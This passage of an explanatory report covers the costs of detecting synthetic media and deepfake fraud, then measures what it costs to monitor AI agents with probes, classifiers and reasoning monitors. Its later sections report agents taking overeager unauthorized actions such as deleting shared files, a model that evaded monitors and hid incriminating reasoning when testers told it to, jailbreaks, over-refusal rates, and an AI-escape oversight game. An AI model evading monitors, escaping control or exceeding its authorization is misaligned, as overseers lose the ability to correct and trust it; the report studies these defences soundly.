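Only the last ground for dispute concerns a matching error. Better software would do little to resolve disputes over consent or parody, which depend on documents and judgment. A claim doesn't add a strike to the uploader's channel, so a mistaken claim does less lasting harm than a mistaken copyright strike, but the video can stay hidden during the dispute. YouTube's announcement doesn't include the share of disputes that succeed, which would help measure how often claims are wrong.

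Creators have also complained about a separate campaign against low-quality AI video. In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that people who make their own videos without showing their faces say YouTube's recommendations now put them at a disadvantage. YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for "AI slop" on a five-point scale. These ratings may be unreliable, since viewers in Shykula and colleagues' test mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes.

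### YouTube's measures for music

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that it would extend likeness detection to singing voices. Artists who opt in can ask YouTube to remove AI-generated imitations or leave them up. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) also announces that YouTube will stop paying for fully AI-generated tracks out of its subscription income. Such tracks can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI as an aid keep their full income, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026).

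The voice tool, like the face tool, looks for particular people. The payment rule requires YouTube to decide whether AI generated a whole track, and a mistake costs a human musician money. Partly AI-generated music makes this harder. When Liu, Meerza and colleagues used a generator to remix human recordings, Deezer's method classified 37% of the results as human, while another detector flagged them all. Either result could be correct, depending on how much AI involvement a platform allows.

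Flynn reports that, among rival services, Tidal will ban fully AI-generated music from December 9, while Spotify labels AI-generated artists and limits recommendations.

### Watermarks and signed provenance

A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty if the maker of a file supplies evidence of its origin. A generator can add a watermark while it creates a file, or a separate program can add one afterwards. Resemble AI, which sells such technology, notes that both approaches need a matching program to find the mark.

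In a simple watermarking scheme, the generator makes 10,000 spots in a picture slightly brighter or darker, following a secret pattern. The checker uses the same pattern to count how many spots match it. In an unmarked picture, about 5,000 match by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. If compression damages a marked picture so that only 5,500 spots match, the count is still ten standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures. A threshold of 5,300 would catch almost all such damaged pictures and wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a billion.

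The count takes about 10,000 additions, far less computation than running a neural network. Many real watermarks need a network to read them, but usually only a single pass. The main advantage over an ordinary detector is that the designers can calculate the false positive rate, which is how often an unmarked picture will match their secret pattern. The developer of a detector has to estimate that rate from samples of authentic media that may soon be out of date.

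Signed provenance works differently. The camera, editing program or generator computes a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. To check the file, a program

1. computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record,
2. uses the signer's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the record, and
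3. looks up whether the key belongs to a company on a list of trusted signers.

An ordinary processor can check a short clip's signed provenance record in a fraction of a second, without a neural network. But a screenshot or a platform's own compression can discard the record. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a scene is real, since someone can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake.

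Watermarks and signed records don't help platforms identify synthetic media from makers who don't use them. Someone who runs an open generator at home can often delete the code that adds the watermark, and a seller of criminal face-swap software has no reason to include it. Most authentic media come from cameras and phones that don't sign anything, so a missing record is weak evidence that a file is fake.

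Marks change the cost of catching fakes even when only some fakes carry them. In the example of a million uploads, suppose that marks identify 800 of the 1,000 fakes at almost no cost. The detector then catches 180 of the other 200 and still produces 9,990 false alarms. Each fake the detector catches now costs about $38 instead of $8, and many of those 200 come from people who deliberately avoided marks. The average cost across all 980 fakes caught is about $7.

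CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs* summarizes a study for the EU's intellectual property office that found uneven adoption of watermarking and provenance methods and large differences in their cost and robustness. Without a common standard, a platform needs a separate program to check for each company's watermark. Companies may hesitate to share these programs, because an attacker with a copy could alter a file until the program no longer detected the mark.

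### Whether labels reach the viewer

Platforms often fail to use marks that are already in a file. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance record intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labeled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had placed on them. Reading a record takes too little computing to explain these results. The platforms had either discarded the marks or chosen not to show them prominently.

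Asking makers to label their own work isn't reliable either. By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Political campaigns are easier to identify and hold responsible than anonymous uploaders, so people who intend to deceive are unlikely to label their work more often.

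In music, SubmitHub ran its detector on a million tracks and reported that 38% featured AI. Houghton (2026) adds in *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* that 31% of creators denied it. Some of the denials may be true, since Boisvert lists SubmitHub among the tools that raise false alarms.

### Labeling laws

The EU AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form, which need not be a watermark. Deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest need a clear label, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. In late 2025, the European Commission had proposed giving companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of generators already on the market.

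The European Commission commissioned three technical studies of marking and detecting AI-generated content (*Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). The studies supported a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on June 10 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Guidelines on who has to comply followed on July 20, according to PPC Land (2026).

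California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generators to embed hidden marks and offer a free tool that detects them. A 2025 amendment moved the start date for these duties to August 2, 2026. It also addresses the failure that The Washington Post found by requiring large platforms, starting in January 2027, to show users the provenance data in a file and forbidding them to knowingly remove it.

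China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, are the most detailed for platforms. Generators must add both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A platform first reads the metadata and, if it finds a mark, labels the item as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares that the item is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of a generator, it labels the item as suspected. This works much like a cascade, starting with the evidence that is easiest to check and most reliable. If a detector wrongly flags an authentic item, the item gets only the weakest label, but even that can harm a musician or a journalist.

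## Case records: fraud with synthetic media and the checks that stop it

Labels on uploads do little to protect the target of a fraud, because the fake usually arrives by telephone, video call or private message. The profit from such attacks depends on what victims lose and what attackers spend. Police and banks record the losses, but they often can't tell which ones involved synthetic media.

### What the official figures count

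The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classifies 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of total losses).

The FBI applies this label to any complaint that refers to AI. It therefore covers people who received messages written by a chatbot, and presumably people who put money into a fake AI trading program. It leaves out victims who never realized they were hearing a cloned voice. The label was new in 2025, so the figures can't show a trend yet.

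| Type of fraud | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as an executive or a supplier, sometimes by telephone or video call, to redirect a company's payment. A cloned voice or swapped face would probably help most in this fraud and the three listed below it. The AI-related losses in those four rows total $69 million, or 0.3% of all reported losses, and some of that went to fraudsters who used only AI-written text. Investment fraud could add much more, since fraudsters use fake videos of celebrities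 to attract investors, but the FBI doesn't separate losses involving those videos from losses involving AI-written conversations.

*Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, puts total thefts in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. It sorts scams into eight types by the story the victim believed, not by the technology used. Losses from "CEO fraud", in which a caller or writer poses as the victim's boss, fell by 53% to £5.6 million, although they should have risen if voice cloning had made impersonation much more profitable. Losses to people posing as bank staff or police also fell, while losses to investment scams rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. UK Finance credits the banks' investment in prevention and customer education for the falls. The case figures leave out failed attempts, so they can't show whether criminals tried impersonation less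 often or failed more often.

### Vendors' growth rates

A Hong Kong lawmaker cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024, according to *LCQ9*, a written government reply to the legislature. The government later reported that police received three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November that year. Police recorded 3,930 cases of online investment fraud in the same year. Victims may have missed or failed to report many deepfakes, but a growth rate means little without the number of cases.

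The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts the growth of deepfake videos at 900% a year. At that rate, the number would multiply by a thousand in three years. The Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) repeats figures from two companies that sell identity checks. iProov reported that attacks feeding fake video into identity checks rose 783% in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% rise in 2025. These percentages don't show how many attacks there were, since a rise from 12 to 106 would also be 783%. A vendor's count can also grow because it gains customers or detects more, and a blocked attempt costs the victim nothing. Forecasts that extend these rates have the same weaknesses.

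Scam attempts can also rise much faster than successful scams. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions. UK Finance counted only 7% more cases in which a scammer tricked a customer into making a payment.

### The Arup payments

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. He had doubts, but joined a video meeting in which the officer and several colleagues were all fake. Police said the scammers had used public footage from YouTube and recorded the fakes in advance, with no live interaction, according to *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*.

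The "officer" gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. Further payment instructions came by instant message, China Daily (2024) reported. Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, Fortune (2024) reported.

The attackers' spending is unknown, so every cost in this ledger is an estimate:

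| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the fake meeting | $560–2,250 | Five people, ten minutes each, five tries per usable clip, at the 2026 chip costs given earlier |
| Research, messages and calls | $9,600 | Assumed 480 hours at $20 |
| Bank accounts and laundering | $2.56 million | Assumed 10% of the takings |
| Money taken | $25.6 million | Reported loss |

Computing makes up at most a fifth of the spending before the first transfer, and less than a thousandth of the total. It may have cost far less, because Tech Monitor reported that a police superintendent believed the fraudster had downloaded videos and added fake voices, which takes much less computing than generating whole scenes.

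After laundering, the attackers would keep $23 million, so this kind of attack would pay if one attempt in 1,900 succeeded. But Arup's loss was exceptional. The FBI's 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise had an average loss of $224,000. For a loss of that size, one attempt in 17 would have to succeed if each took the same effort.

Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud before the first payment. A five-minute call before each of the 15 transfers would have taken 75 minutes in total. A second approver might not have helped, because the scammers had told other employees to attend the meeting. A detector could have been used on the meeting, but not on the text messages that followed.

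### A $6 million payment that a bank stopped

In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving a compromised email that seemed to come from a title company. The FBI asked the banks to freeze the account. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account.

Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire. The FBI mentions no synthetic media in this case, but a cloned voice would have made no difference to the check, because the bank reacted to the account's history.

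The attackers failed because they reused a bank account. Its owner was another scam victim, whom they had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. An attacker can cheaply generate a new face for every target, but needs a working bank account to receive each payment.

### What scam operations pay for

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, or about $117,000 per complaint. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. The workers contact strangers, build trust, show them fake profits, and demand "taxes" when the victims try to withdraw their money.

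Most of this work is conversation. Romance scams in Britain involved an average of 9.7 payments each, according to UK Finance. Suppose a scammer whose time is worth $5 an hour spends 100 hours on one victim. That labor is worth $500, while two months of daily ten-minute face-swapped calls use less than 60 cents of electricity. Criminals who use forced labor avoid normal wages, but they still have to house, guard and supervise the workers.

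AI may therefore save these operations more through text than through fake video. The FBI notes that scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. But Group-IB found that call centers still rely on people for the critical stages, which suggests that this saving has limits.

Fraudsters also have to move the money, which gives investigators a chance to freeze it. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and helped freeze 58% of the money. The share frozen is probably lower across all fraud, because the team had the transaction details for the cases it took on.

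### The price of checks that ignore the media

A call-back works against an email, a cloned voice or a perfect video. ThePrint recommends using numbers that the company has verified in advance, since a fraudster can supply a false one. IFEC's *AI scams* (2025) repeats advice from Hong Kong police to use a secret code word, which takes only seconds. The same list includes asking a caller to make specific gestures, which would have exposed Arup's recorded meeting, but a live face-swapping program may be able to follow them.

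The table compares staff costs for a company with 10,000 genuine payment requests a year. It assumes wages of $20 an hour, and that 200 requests involve a new account or an unusually large sum:

| Check | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voice detector on every request, two-minute review of each false alarm | 28 hours | $560 |
| Five-minute call-back for every request | 833 hours | $16,667 |
| Five-minute call-back for the 200 risky requests | 17 hours | $333 |
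| Ten-minute review by a second approver for the same 200 | 33 hours | $667 |

The detector row uses the 8.4% error rate of Pascu and colleagues' browser plug-in and assumes that every request arrives by voice. The detector would also miss 8.4% of fakes. Calling back about everything costs 30 times as much as running the detector, but calling back only about risky requests costs less and doesn't go out of date when a new generator appears. Callbacks fail if employees skip them under pressure.

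Delaying a payment takes almost no staff time and gives the other checks time to work, but the supplier has to wait. An expert quoted by Construction Briefing warned that money is probably gone seconds after it reaches a fraudster's account, and recommended making doubtful transfers harder to complete immediately.

Call-backs do little against investment and romance scams, because the victim already has the scammer's real number. Scams that divert a payment meant for a genuine recipient made up just under a quarter of British losses from payments that customers authorized. For the rest, someone has to interrupt a victim who believes the scammer's story. British bank branches train staff to spot these victims and call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. The FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency fraud,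 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. It estimates that the notifications saved them $226 million.

### Checking the camera

Banks that open accounts online often compare an applicant's live face with an identity document. An attacker can swap the face and feed the result to the bank's app in place of the camera's picture, a technique called camera injection. *Unmasking Cybercrime* assessed 17 face-swapping tools collected from criminal forums, Telegram and other social media:

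| Capability | Tools out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Runs in a browser | 10 |
| Preserves subtle expressions | 6 |
| Swaps faces in real time | 5 |
| Swaps in real time and can feed a live identity check | 3 |
| Clones voices | 0 |

These results come from the tools' websites and documentation, not from tests. Sellers may exaggerate, so even three could be too many. The count could also be too low, because the collection ended in April 2025 and covered a small part of the market.

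The World Economic Forum also assessed eight injection tools, and the commercial ones cost about $10 to $3,000. Half of the eight required the attacker to remove the phone's built-in restrictions. Most struggled to stay in sync with unpredictable prompts, and the tools generally failed against apps that check themselves for tampering.

A bank's app can look for virtual cameras and altered phones, and measure how quickly a face responds to a random prompt or a flash from the screen. Checking the camera takes far less computing than analyzing its picture, and the check still works when face generators improve. A virtual camera installed deep in the operating system is harder to spot, because it appears to apps as real hardware. The prompts also take up customers' time, about 28 hours in total for 10,000 applicants if each applicant spends ten seconds on them.

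### Whether researchers prepared for the wrong harms

*The Deepfakes We Missed*, published in May 2026, argues that detection research concentrated on a threat that didn't arrive. It classified 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71% concerned face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures. Another 28.5% concerned audio, almost all of it prerecorded. One paper focused on intimate images made by the victim's peers, and none on live scam calls.

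The paper found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The paper gives three reasons for the mismatch between research and harm: old benchmarks make it easier to publish on familiar problems, legal and ethical limits restrict the collection of intimate images, and political fakes attract attention.

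Its evidence on fraud is much weaker. It cites the FBI for losses in the billions and rapid growth over several years, but the FBI's AI-related total is $893 million and covers one year. It also presents Arup as an example of voice-clone and real-time fraud, although police described a recording.

The label "public figure" may also understate how useful the existing research is. A detector can look for the seam around a swapped face whether the face belongs to a president or a loan applicant. In 2023, Hong Kong police broke up a group suspected of using face swaps to apply for online loans, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. Research on face swaps is relevant to that crime, though detectors' drop in accuracy on new generators limits how much of it applies.

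The best objection to the paper is that detection may not be the main remedy for the harms that have grown. Classmates who share a fake intimate image may know that it is fake, and the victim needs them to stop and the platform to remove the copies. The paper answers that AI has greatly increased the scale of these harms. That is a good reason to spend more on prevention, but not necessarily on detectors. Some of the paper's own proposals, such as matching known images and supporting victims, don't depend on recognizing AI-generated media.

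The case for detecting cloned voices during calls depends on the detector's error rate. At an error rate of 8.4%, someone who receives 1,000 genuine calls a year would get 84 false warnings and would probably turn the detector off. A code word avoids this problem, but only for families who agreed on one before the call.

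## Measurements: what it costs to monitor AI agents

A bank can stop a fraudulent payment by checking the payment, however convincing the voice that requested it. The operator of an AI agent can likewise check the agent's actions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. At each step, it reads the conversation so far, issues a command to a tool such as a web browser or a database, and reads the result. A monitor is a model or program that checks what the agent does or intends to do. It may check for misuse by the user or for actions that exceed the agent's instructions.

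### Where the comparison with media holds

AI agent monitors face the same problems of volume, rare events and false alarms as media detectors, but the computing costs differ. A platform checks files that other people made, so whether it spends more on computing than the attackers depends on how rare fakes are. An agent's operator pays for both the agent and the monitor. If monitoring takes 1% of the agent's computing, that share stays the same however rare harmful actions are.

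An AI agent's operator has more evidence than a media detector, which usually has only the finished file. A monitor can examine each step the agent takes, often its written reasoning, and sometimes the activity inside its neural network. The operator can also block a single action or pause the agent.

Pausing an agent helps only if the monitor flags the misuse in time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. They counted a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The median window was ten messages long when a user had spread a harmful task over several requests, and two when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on the two kinds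 of misuse, but every monitor was poor at raising its first flag inside the window on the spread-out tasks. The benchmark also allows a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for most services.

### Three kinds of monitor

The cheapest monitor is a probe, a small formula or network that reads the agent's activations. Activations are the numbers that the agent's layers have to compute anyway when it processes text. A text classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the conversation and returns a score. The most expensive monitor is a second large model that reasons in writing about what the agent is doing.

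At two FLOPs per parameter for each token (in text, a word or part of a word), the overhead of the last two kinds of monitor is roughly this:

overhead ≈ (monitor's parameters × tokens it processes) / (agent's parameters × tokens it processes)

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a probe that needs 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. For an agent with 27 billion parameters, the overheads would be these:

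| Monitor | Share of the agent's computing |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0007% |
| Classifier with 4 billion parameters, reading each token once | 15% |
| Second model as large as the agent, reading each token once | 100% |
| The same model, rereading the whole history at each of 100 equal steps | about 5,000% |

The last row is high because rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. A monitor can avoid most of this by storing its earlier computations or reading only part of the history. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) put the best-case cost of a reasoning monitor at 4 to 64 times that of the agent's own turn, and the cost of an internal readout at almost nothing.

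In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a monitor used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them for the prompt and the rest for its answer. Running a separate model also takes memory and time. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that even its slowest probe was more than twice as fast as running the smallest separate classifier before the main model. The probes and main model together needed 6.5 to 7 GB of memory, while the setups with a separate classifier needed 8 to 22.8 GB.

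### Anthropic's classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, and used it to generate training examples. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer from Claude, Anthropic's model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the overhead by sampling 1,000 exchanges from real traffic and counting the tokens that each classifier would process.

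The system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and led Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They paid people to attack each one and counted serious failures, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction:

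| Design | Computing relative to the first | Real requests refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

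The third design, a cascade, cost 5.4 times less than the second. More than half of that saving came from a newer model and better software, which alone made the larger classifier three times cheaper. The fourth design cut the cost by another factor of eight. It replaced the small classifier, which had accounted for 77% of the computing, with a probe, and it sent 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier, down from about 10%.

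Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it monitors.

The improvement in false alarms is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and set its threshold themselves, it refused only 0.073% of real requests, so much of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the new design. At 0.05%, a million harmless requests would still lead to 500 refusals.

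The evidence that the final system misses less is also weak. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The eightfold saving doesn't depend on such small counts.

A cascade works poorly if both stages make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers. The final system therefore averages the two scores for any exchange the probe escalates. On its own, the probe was almost as good as the larger classifier at catching jailbreaks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

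### Google's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. These are difficult to separate from legitimate security work. The table compares two probes with three Gemini models that received instructions to classify the same requests:

| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed |
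|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole input, so a few harmful lines in a very long document barely change the score. The selected probe averages its score over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This let Kramár and colleagues train it only on short requests. Training an older type of probe on long requests gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

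The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. It missed 42% of the requests that the researchers had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the other requests to Flash. When Flash handled 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also report that a cascade can do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

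Their overall error measure gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because attacks are rare, a single missed attack can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would count for about 1,000 times as much. A company that expected more attacks, or worse ones, would choose a lower threshold.

### Checking an agent's actions

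The Anthropic and Google systems above mainly look for users who ask for dangerous help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a monitor decides instead.

Most actions never reach the monitor's classifier because fixed rules allow the agent to read files and to edit files inside the project, where the user can reverse the changes. For the remaining actions, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, erring toward blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding. The second reading adds little computation because the program can reuse almost all of it from the first.

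| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous one that the agent takes to help but that the user hasn't authorized, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to clean up. Suppose 1,000 of a million checked actions are overeager. The second stage would let another 104 of them through, but would prevent about 81,000 wrong blocks. The share of blocks that are correct would rise from 1% to 17%.

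The miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A wrong block does less harm here than on a media platform because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, but auto mode involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

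People may be worse than the monitor at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, which is the habit of ignoring alarms that Axelsson worried about in 1999. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic does not give auto mode's overhead as a percentage, only as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call".

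### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI has published an alert count for its earlier monitor, a much more thorough system. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, to review internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that tens of millions of sessions over five months produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to review each one.

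In August 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers check the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. The investigators examine the model's commands, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, though this varies widely between workloads.

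OpenAI's figure is about 20 times Anthropic's 1%, but the systems do different jobs. Anthropic's checks an exchange for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's checks long tasks for unauthorized access, data theft and sabotage. Neither company has published a miss rate for OpenAI's kind of task, so it isn't possible to calculate how much the extra computing improves detection.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they must pause the activity. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so this protects mainly against harm that builds up over hours. Auto mode checks each command before it runs, but has to decide much faster. *Exstill* (2026) describes a similar compromise in another OpenAI system, a reasoning model that checks content against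 safety rules. Smaller classifiers choose what the model examines, and it sometimes runs in parallel so that users don't have to wait.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it began monitoring all outside use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. If this trend continues, monitors that read a model's reasoning will catch less for the same cost.

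### Whether a more expensive monitor is more accurate

In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower overall error than the more expensive Pro. Pro missed about twice as many harmful requests but flagged half as many legitimate security questions. Neither model had an adjustable threshold, so this difference may only mean that Pro has a higher bar for flagging. The result is weak evidence that Flash is the better judge, but it doesn't support paying more for Pro.

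*The Oversight Gap* (2026) compares monitors with the best accuracy that the total variation distance (TV) allows. At a TV of 1, where a perfect monitor would make no mistakes, nine language models fell short by an average of 39 percentage points. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points. It had no clear relation to model capability, although nine models are too few to reveal a small effect.

A 20-line program made no mistakes on the same task. Some of the language models also scored 99.7% to 100% once the researchers told them what to compare. Using a more capable model without those instructions did not achieve this.

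Giving a monitor more to read can also make it less accurate. Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to justify itself. Leaving out the extra text therefore reduced computation and improved accuracy on these actions. But when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier blocked actions that the user had clearly requested.

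### When the agent is more capable than its overseer

A cheap monitor is often less capable than the agent it watches, and people may eventually have to rely on weaker models to oversee much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the size of this gap affects the result. They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used Elo ratings, the system known from chess:

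chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

*G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is its opponent's. The overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal, and one in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. The slopes of the lines show which side gains more as models improve. Suppose two models start with equal ratings and both gain 400 points of general ability. If this adds 240 points to the overseer's rating and 80 to its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 72%. If the gains are reversed, it falls to 28%.

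The last column gives the estimated chance of success against an opponent with 400 points more general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group discussion | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
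| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, so Debate is not a real exception.

These estimates already assume the best use of a chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable, general ability adds equally to both sides' ratings, and the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

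| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but there are more of them, and the whole process fails if any step fails. If the overseer has no advantage over a system of equal ability, a single step is best.

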